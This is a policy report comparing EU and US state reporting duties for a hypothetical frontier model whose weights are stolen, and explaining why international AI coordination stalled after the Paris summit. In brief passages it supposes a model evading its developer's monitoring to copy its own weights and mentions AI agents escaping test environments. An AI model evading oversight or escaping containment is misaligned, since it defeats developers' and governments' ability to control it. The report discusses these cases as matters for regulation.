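A hypothetical San Francisco developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and $30 billion of AI spending over three years. Its new model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. These figures put the model above every compute threshold and make the company large under every American definition. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has a testing agreement with CAISI. On 1 February 2027 it will give the model to a few banks and electricity companies so that they can repair their software, and on 1 March it will release the model to everyone. By then New York's law and most of Illinois's will have taken effect.

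| Document or step | Recipient | When | Public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing | No | Binding |
| Full safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of confirming it | Summary, where necessary | Binding duty; the Code sets the details |
| Published safety framework | Everyone | In place before release | Yes, with redactions | Binding in California and New York; in Illinois from 2028 |
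| Full model report | AI Office | By release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later | Summary, where necessary | Binding duty; the Code sets the details |
| Transparency report | Everyone | By release | Yes, with redactions | Binding in all three states |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | By release in the EU | Yes | Binding |
| Summary of risks from in-house use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months | No | Binding |
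| Access to the model under the June order | Federal agencies | From 2 January at the earliest | No | Voluntary |
| Access to the model for testing | CAISI; British and Japanese institutes | By agreement | Usually not | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima Process report | OECD | No legal deadline | Yes | Voluntary |
| Disclosure statement and model report | Commerce Department | Current statement on file; report by release | Partly | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |

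New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep details of their ownership and business on file with a state agency, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

If one of the banks receiving the model in February is French, giving it the model may count as placing the model on the EU market, which would make the model report due a month earlier. California's transparency report is due when outsiders first get the model to use, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A bank that uses the model to repair its own software is doing neither, so the company would probably have to publish its report on 1 February, while it was still trying to avoid publicity about the model. The FRONTIER Act would let the company send the report to the Commerce Department first and publish it later.

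The AI Office receives far more detail than the American public does. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the model report must give the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. California requires only a summary of the risk assessments and their results, so the company can write the European report first and shorten it for California.

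The two versions have to agree, because SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk. But California officials might never notice a discrepancy, because SB 53 gives them no right to see the European report.

### One framework for Brussels and Sacramento

The company can also write most of its safety framework once. METR (2025) has published a public-domain template that follows the EU Code. The template's headings cover how a company identifies risks, decides whether they are acceptable, tests its models, protects them, monitors them after release and divides responsibility among its staff. California's ten subjects overlap heavily with these.

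| Part of the framework | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Thresholds of the company's choosing |
| Safeguards, outside testing, security, governance | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation of large populations | Required | Not required |
| Forecast of when a model will reach a new tier | Required | Not required |
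| Risks from the company's own use of the model | Part of the general assessment | A separate subject |
| How the company decides that a changed model needs a new report | Partly covered | Required |
| Version for officials | Unredacted | None |
| Version for the public | Summary, where necessary | Full text, with redactions |

A framework written to meet the EU's requirements would therefore need only short additions for California, chiefly on in-house use and modified models. One written only for California would lack the tiers, the forecasts and a category of risk that the EU requires developers to cover.

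A single document does have a legal drawback for the company, because both California and the EU could take action against it for breaking a promise it had written only for the EU. Its lawyers might prefer to publish a document with fewer commitments in California. Anthropic already keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its voluntary policy.

The company could reasonably write a shared core with two annexes. Promises about manipulation would go in the European annex, since the framework SB 53 requires covers only catastrophic risk. Promises about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would go in the core, where either government could enforce them. This would expose the company to more legal risk, but it would also make the company more likely to keep its promises.

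### The weights are stolen

On Monday 3 May 2027, the company's security team finds that an intruder has copied the model's weights. The Code grades its deadlines for a first report by the kind of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

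The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, and the company must report if it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". The Code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The company would therefore have to report an intruder who opened the files but copied nothing.

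In California, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the New York and Illinois definitions as also requiring actual harm.

| Regime | Does theft count before anyone is harmed? | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | 5 days | Binding duty to report "without undue delay"; the Code sets the days |
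| California | No | 15 days after discovery | Binding |
| New York and Illinois | No | 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Yes | 15 days after discovery | Discussion draft |
| Japan, November outline | Probably not | Not yet set | Proposed |
| Britain; White House accord | No reporting duty | None | Voluntary |

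The company's deadlines therefore depend on what the thieves do next. In this example, the company learns on 10 June that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and that a patient has died.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Reports the theft to the Commerce Department | FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| 8 May | Sends its first report to the AI Office | EU, five days | Binding duty |
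| 5 June | Sends an update, then another at least every four weeks | EU | Binding duty |
| 11 June | Warns the police or another suitable authority, if more lives are in imminent danger | California, 24 hours | Binding |
| 13 June | Reports to New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Binding |
| 15 June | Reports the hospital attack to the AI Office, or by 12 June if the disruption is irreversible | EU, five or two days | Binding duty |
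| 25 June | Reports to California | 15 days | Binding |
| 60 days after resolving the incident | Sends its final report to the AI Office | EU | Binding duty |

The Code sets this deadline in days and others in business days, so the company shouldn't assume that a deadline of Saturday 8 May moves to Monday. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to officials. A full analysis of the cause can follow. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider must report what it knows and record what is missing.

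The company can probably never get the weights back, but the Code still allows it to treat the incident as resolved. It has to repair the harm "if possible", then assess and reduce the remaining risks. If it did this by 1 July, its final report would be due by 30 August.

California, the company's home state, could be the last government to receive a report, 53 days after the theft. Requiring harm before a report is due spares officials from reports of every minor intrusion, but it makes little sense for stolen weights, because governments can do most in the days before the thief uses them, by warning hospitals and looking for the copies. The 24-hour rule seems made for a theft that could soon kill people, but it doesn't cover one that hasn't yet hurt anyone, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident.

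There is an exception if a model deceives its developer's monitoring in order to copy its own weights. That could meet California's deception definition before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would then have 15 days from discovery to report the incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

The company could also voluntarily report the theft by a human to California. The statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, even lets members of the public report incidents, though the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review their reports.

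### When one report replaces another

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that declares to the office that it will use the federal standard doesn't have to satisfy the state's reporting rules separately. If it then breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

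Because this rule includes guidance documents, it could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable without an act of Congress. For example, if the Commerce Department published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents within 72 hours, California could designate it, and it would become enforceable against every company that had opted in.

The rule doesn't extend to foreign law, so California can't designate the EU Code, although the Code covers more incidents and has a shorter deadline for most of them. The rule also applies only to incident reports, so a company would still need a Californian framework and transparency report.

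The Commission has proposed a similar shortcut within the EU. Under draft guidance described by Latham & Watkins, companies in sectors with equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity directive, would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under their sector's own rules. The proposal covers high-risk AI systems, so it wouldn't help the developer of a general-purpose model. The Code lets a developer refer to documents it has already sent to the AI Office, but this doesn't avoid repetition between EU and California filings.

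### What each violation could cost

The maximum European fine for this company is 3 per cent of its $50 billion annual revenue, or $1.5 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 11 minutes' revenue.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | Binding |
| California | $1 million per violation | Binding |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Binding from 1 January 2027; Illinois's framework and audit duties from 2028 |
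| FRONTIER Act, reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| Japan, November outline | About $628,000 | Proposed |
| Britain; White House accord | None | Voluntary |

If the company reported the theft to the proposed federal regulator 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million. The penalty could reach the European maximum only after a delay of 1,500 days, or just over four years. In California, the company would owe nothing for never reporting the theft unless someone had died or been injured.

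These maximums exaggerate the difference somewhat. The Commission has to consider how serious a violation was and how long it lasted, and a fine of $1.5 billion for one late report would be hard to defend in court. At the state level, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so officials could try to count several violations on the same day. But even ten violations in each of the three states would cost at most $70 million, less than 5 per cent of the European maximum.

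The company could face a larger penalty if it hadn't protected the weights properly. The Code requires security against at least insiders and a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the company could argue that it had met this minimum. But the Code also requires protection against "other expected threat actors", and the Commission could answer that a developer of this size should expect such thieves. In California, the attorney general would look at the company's own framework. If the company had promised to keep the weights on machines without an internet connection and hadn't done so, that could be a violation even if the theft wasn't reportable.

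### Publication and national security

Most of these differences result in duplicate work. A company that must report within both 72 hours and 15 days can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It can also add the extra risks that EU rules cover to the framework that California requires. The duties conflict only when one government prohibits what another requires.

Duties to publish safety information need not conflict with duties to keep classified information secret, because California's SB 53 and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act both allow redactions for national security. If the NSA told a company its score on a classified hacking test, the company could leave the score out of its transparency report without breaking state law.

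The European rules are less consistent. A developer can redact its model report to the AI Office if the national security laws that apply to the developer require it. That exception could cover the five samples from a nerve-agent test, if American law restricted the details. The Code has no such exception for the safety framework, although the framework is a general plan and should rarely contain state secrets.

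The gap is more serious for incident reports. The Code lets a company redact these only as far as other EU law requires, so American secrecy law doesn't justify a redaction. In the example, the FBI might tell the company in confidence that a particular foreign government had stolen the weights, and classify how it knew. The Code requires the company to describe the chain of events and eventually the cause. The company could report the intrusion and say that American law prevented it from identifying the thief, but that wouldn't strictly satisfy the Code.

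The AI Office would be unwise to punish a company for this, and the company could argue that the AI Act requires only "relevant information". Still, the Commission should settle the matter beforehand by extending the national-security exception for model reports to the rules on incidents. To prevent abuse, it could require the company to name the law it is relying on and describe what kind of information it has removed.

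### Export controls and foreign testers

Export controls could produce a harder conflict. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's employees. If the Commerce Department issued an order like the one against Fable 5, giving European officials that access without a licence would be an illegal export. Refusing access could lead to a European fine, and a foreign government's prohibition isn't automatically a defence in EU law.

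Inviting the officials to San Francisco wouldn't solve the problem, because the controls also cover foreigners inside the United States. The Commission can use independent experts, so it might appoint an American expert to test the model there. That person could probably run the tests without a licence but might need one to send the detailed results to Brussels. The company could also stop offering the model in Europe, but that might not end an investigation into what it had already done.

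This conflict doesn't appear to have happened yet. The order against Fable 5 came before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September, so the two governments had at least found a way to share that model. A standing licence for named European testers would make a repeat of the June order much less awkward.

The dispute over British testing involved political pressure but no legal conflict. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies could comply or refuse without breaking either country's law. A legal conflict would arise if Britain made testing compulsory and Washington replaced its request with a binding order.

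### Late and missing European releases

Companies can also avoid European duties by not offering a model in Europe. This is lawful, and it creates no conflict between laws because no American rule requires a company to sell there. But Europeans may have to wait for a useful tool while people elsewhere learn to use it.

The best-known delays to AI launches in the EU had little to do with frontier-model rules. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months later than in the United States, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was "unpredictable". The licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 then excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Meta offered the text-only versions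 there. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act.

All three decisions came before Article 55 took effect in August 2025. No developer appears to have publicly blamed that article for withholding a frontier model since then. The restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 came from the company's own caution or from the US government. This is weak evidence that Article 55 causes no delay, because a company can postpone a launch without explaining why. A comparison of American and European launch dates before and after August 2025 would be stronger evidence than a few famous cases, if it separated the models from products with their own legal problems, such as features that read users' messages.

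Little in the rules requires a long delay. The company in the example needs no approval from the AI Office, and most of the work is testing it should do anyway. A company that had skipped those tests would need more time, but that delay would be useful.

### Common forms and mutual recognition

A common incident form would be the easiest improvement. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved in-house use. The FRONTIER Act requires the same and lets officials add to the list. The EU has a template for reporting serious incidents with systemic-risk models, which requires much more information. If the Commission added fields for the American definitions and for in-house use, the company could send the same form to every office.

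The same approach could work for safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) finds that the EU and American states are converging on these frameworks, and argues that China should require them too. CSIS is more cautious about this consensus, warning that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. A shared form can't fix those disagreements. For example, California could adopt the whole European form and still not require reports of stolen model weights.

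Mutual recognition would go further, with each government accepting work done for the other. EU and US regulators already generally rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, after checking that the other side's inspectors were competent, but each still decides which medicines to approve. Governments could treat AI tests the same way. If the British institute spent four weeks testing a model for bioweapons risks, the AI Office could accept the results and still reach its own view on whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

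At present, California could reasonably accept a European incident report in place of its own, but the Commission could not reasonably accept a Californian one. A European report of stolen weights contains nearly everything California might need, while a Californian report may come weeks later or not at all.

Some duplication is arguably worth keeping, because officials in one place may investigate an event that officials elsewhere decided wasn't reportable. California decided it didn't need a report on the Hugging Face attack, but the Commission later demanded information about it. If every government relied on a single office, a mistake there would affect them all. A company with $50 billion in revenue can afford to send the same file to four offices, so recognition should reduce repeated testing and rewriting, but not the number of governments that receive the evidence.

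Confidentiality is another obstacle. California's statute lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and other parts of the state government, but doesn't mention foreign authorities. In international mergers, companies already sign waivers that let American and European competition officials discuss their files. AI developers could sign similar waivers when they submit a report.

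California could make the most useful change by itself. It could count the theft of model weights as an incident even if no one has been hurt, and let its emergency office accept a copy of the EU report in place of its own form. In the example, the state would have learned of the theft by 18 May, more than three weeks before the company heard about the attack in Lyon.

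## Why international coordination slowed after the Paris summit

The United States, China and the European Union have never agreed on binding rules for frontier models, but the first two global AI summits, in 2023 and 2024, produced a joint warning about catastrophic risk and a set of promises from companies. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Both signed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, but it contained no concrete commitments. The change of administration in Washington is the best single explanation for the slowdown. Government testers and scientists still worked together, and in September 2026 the US and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

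### What each summit produced

| Summit | Main results | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI; plan for a scientific report | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company promises to publish safety frameworks; plan for common risk thresholds | 16 companies, later 20; for the thresholds, 27 countries and the EU, without China |
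| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI; investment pledges | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits; voluntary projects | 86 countries, including the US, China and Britain, and two organisations |
| Geneva, 2027 | Planned | |

Governments first designed these summits to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI (TIME, 2026). In the Bletchley declaration, they agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading developers that government experts should test new models before release.

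In Seoul, ministers committed to working out common thresholds before the Paris summit. These were to be levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. Under such a threshold, a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent might have needed the same safeguards in every participating country. The Paris summit ended without any common thresholds, and governments have not agreed on any since.

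The Paris meeting, which France chaired with India, was much broader. Its declaration dealt with jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at the meeting. The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) puts the accompanying boost at $200 billion. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources among the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars, along with secure and trusted systems.

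Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi text, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Headlines said 88 countries signed, but that total includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund (ThePrint, 2026). More joined later, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site.

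Several developers also promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, which companies had promised to do in Seoul.

### Two opposite reasons for refusing in Paris

The American government does not appear to have published a separate explanation for refusing to sign, so the best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", attacked the EU's rules for online platforms and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments, which his audience understood to mean China.

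A British government spokesperson, by contrast, said the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

Some evidence supports the British explanation. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. But Britain later signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments on security either. Ministers had also reportedly delayed their AI bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Britain probably had real objections to the Paris text, but would probably have signed it anyway if the United States had.

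### What became of the Seoul promises

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting thresholds for severe risk and explaining how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. CSIS nevertheless ranks these commitments among the two lightest of the nine texts it compared, and thinks weeks of negotiation with the companies probably shaped them.

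Most of the largest American developers had a framework out by the deadline, although Meta, Microsoft and Amazon finished theirs only in the last days. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the summit, then missed its own date for the final version and published it in August 2025. The testing group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of that year:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind and Magic
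- Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI

Eight signatories were missing from METR's list, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Some had stopped trying to build frontier models, so the gap is a little less serious than it looks. Mistral and IBM have since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk.

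No government was responsible for checking whether the companies followed their frameworks. Researchers and campaigners tried to check from outside. In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, which it published weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company but couldn't see its unpublished tests, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

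Promises similar to the Seoul commitments now have more force in California and the EU, where legislators wrote them into law. The commitments therefore helped produce binding rules, but separately in each jurisdiction. A Chinese developer that signed the commitments and sells only in China is subject to neither law.

### The American turn

The slowdown should be explained by something that changed around the time of the Paris summit. The clearest change was that Trump took office as US president three weeks earlier.

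Since then, his administration has consistently opposed international AI institutions. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The following February, when the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can only publish reports, so American opposition extends well beyond binding rules. That month the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, apparently because it created no institution that could later impose rules.

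President Trump repeated his position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), instead says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The IANS wording would also cover strong domestic laws, while Anadolu's is aimed at international ones. In both reports, he rejected anything that would control or stifle AI, and conceded that the technology had some bad elements to manage carefully.

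The change in American policy only partly explains the slowdown. The Biden administration had never proposed a treaty on frontier models, and the thresholds planned in Seoul were already behind schedule when Trump took office. Other governments could also have gone ahead without the United States. The EU has shown that a large market can impose duties on American developers without the US government's agreement. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Britain could adopt the EU's definition of a serious incident at any time, but none has.

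### Rivalry with China

American officials have a reason to avoid common limits, because limits that only American companies obeyed would help their Chinese rivals. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Days later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) finds that the two countries have since moved further apart.

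Rivalry between the United States and China better explains why Washington won't accept a cap on its developers' progress than it explains the failure in Paris. The rivalry was already intense in 2023, when the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, yet both countries signed the Bletchley declaration that year. China also signed the Paris declaration, while the United States and Britain, two close allies, refused.

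The US and China can compete over AI and still cooperate in limited ways. Days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The two leaders went ahead with their talks on AI risks anyway.

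### Trade disputes over European digital law

Ten days after the Paris summit, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law.

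These disputes have made it politically awkward for American officials to accept European AI rules, even sensible ones. But they were mostly about online speech, competition and tax, and they didn't stop the EU from applying its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. They explain the lack of mutual recognition between the US and the EU better than they explain the lack of a global agreement.

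### A wider agenda and nobody to check compliance

CSIS says the summits moved from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. The wider agenda brought in many more countries, because a government whose hospitals can't afford computers gets little from a meeting about frontier models. But a text that 86 countries can sign has to be very general, and ministers who come to announce data centres have less time to discuss safety risks such as nerve agents.

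The agenda contributed to the slowdown but was also partly a result of it. France had planned its broader summit in 2024, while Biden was still president, so the change wasn't simply a reaction to Trump. India then had little reason to put binding rules back on the agenda when the United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposed them. A smaller meeting on frontier safety could have run alongside the large one, as the discussion of testing did at Bletchley.

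No international body can check whether a government or company keeps a promise about frontier models. This was also true in 2023, so it can't explain why coordination slowed in 2025, but it limits how far any agreement could go. Officials can test a released model, but they can't easily find out whether a company in another country is secretly training a more powerful one. A government will be reluctant to slow its own developers if it can't tell whether its rival has done the same.

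Some kinds of agreement need much less verification. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money laundering, was not created by a treaty. Its members send experts to examine one another's laws and enforcement, then publish the results and a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Governments could review one another's AI testing in the same way. They could find out that a country had no testers, or that its testers had never had access to a frontier model, without inspecting secret data centres.

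### Testing and scientific advice after Paris

Technical cooperation continued. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts. The network later tested models in ten languages and studied AI agents, and it published both exercises after the Paris summit.

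The United States stayed in the network, but the members dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British and American institutes had each dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. The new title describes the work fairly well, since the members compare ways of measuring what a model can do and leave each government to decide how much danger to accept.

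A common testing method is useful even without a common rule. Suppose British testers give a model ten attempts at each hacking task and Japanese testers give it one. The British testers will probably find the model more capable, and the two governments may then disagree about how dangerous it is only because they tested it differently. But the network can't compel a developer to provide a model. When the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers in September 2026, Britain's role as coordinator gave it no right to object.

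The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley also continued, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts, and the second in February 2026, with more than 100. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what models can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work, but doesn't recommend particular laws. The United States reportedly declined to endorse the second edition. That somewhat reduced the report's political influence, though a state legislator or a hospital can still use its findings.

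It is therefore fair to say that work on common rules has stalled, but the science has not. The risk is that the science moves further ahead of the rules. Governments now have far better evidence about frontier models than they had at Bletchley, but they still have not agreed on what a developer should do when a test gives a bad result.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and other groups. The resolution set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

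The panel partly duplicates Bengio's report but gives poorer countries a larger role. This could make its conclusions more widely acceptable, particularly to governments that were not represented in San Francisco. It could also slow the panel down, and a report on last year's models may be of limited use to an official deciding about this year's.

António Guterres, who pressed for this work, will step down as Secretary-General at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members to the General Assembly, and a successor who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington could easily give AI less attention.

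The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only binding international treaty on AI. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the Biden administration signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada followed in February 2025, the same month as the Paris summit. The convention binds signatories only if they ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to take effect.

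Even then, the convention would do little about frontier models. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply this to private companies. It excludes national security and doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or report stolen weights. It does show that governments could still finish an AI treaty in 2024 on a subject where most of them already had laws.

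### Washington and Beijing start talking

The US and China have made surprising progress since the Paris summit. Their officials had first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The contacts then lapsed for more than a year. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the newly announced channels for dialogue as uncertain.

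By September the U.S. and Chinese governments had held an AI dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first, but it was only the first under Trump. When Xi visited Washington that month, he proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

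During the visit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

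The incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou and attacked hospital computers in Ohio, American officials might well take it for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from the Chinese government, with enough technical detail for the Americans to check, could prevent retaliation. But Chinese officials would first have to learn about the escape from the company that ran the test, and then be willing to admit it.

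The governments also haven't published a definition of an incident, and they use different names for the technology. CBS News reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers throughout to "AI". A disagreement about which events to report would matter much more than the name. California and the European Commission reached different conclusions about the attack on Hugging Face, even with detailed legal texts to work from.

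On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next exchange was due that month, but neither government appears to have published an account of it.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An officer who approves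 a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is technically involved in each decision but has too little time to judge it.

### The proposals of late 2026

The summer's escapes from test environments revived interest in international rules. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations to help regulate AI, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). Several world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

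Three days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most developed government proposal, a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports Balakrishnan's view that it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help.

In a framework convention, governments first agree on general aims and a permanent forum, then add specific duties in protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and limits on the damaging chemicals two years later. They used the same method for climate change, with much weaker results. The ozone limits worked partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could replace them. Only a few companies make frontier AI too, but they have no safer substitute to sell.

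| Proposal | Made by | Answers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | US and China, September | Both agreed; no published definition of an incident |
| UN framework convention on AI safety | Singapore, September | No public answer apparent from the US, China or the EU |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | US, November | China had agreed to a dialogue; no published results |
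| Cooperation on safety, with AI under human control | China, November | Trump accepted human control of major military decisions but opposed regulation |
| Agreement through the G20 in 2027 | Britain, November | Too early for formal answers |

None of these is a detailed proposal for common thresholds. The closest is a discussion between researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic about measures that laboratories could use to pace their own progress, but those measures would not bind any government.

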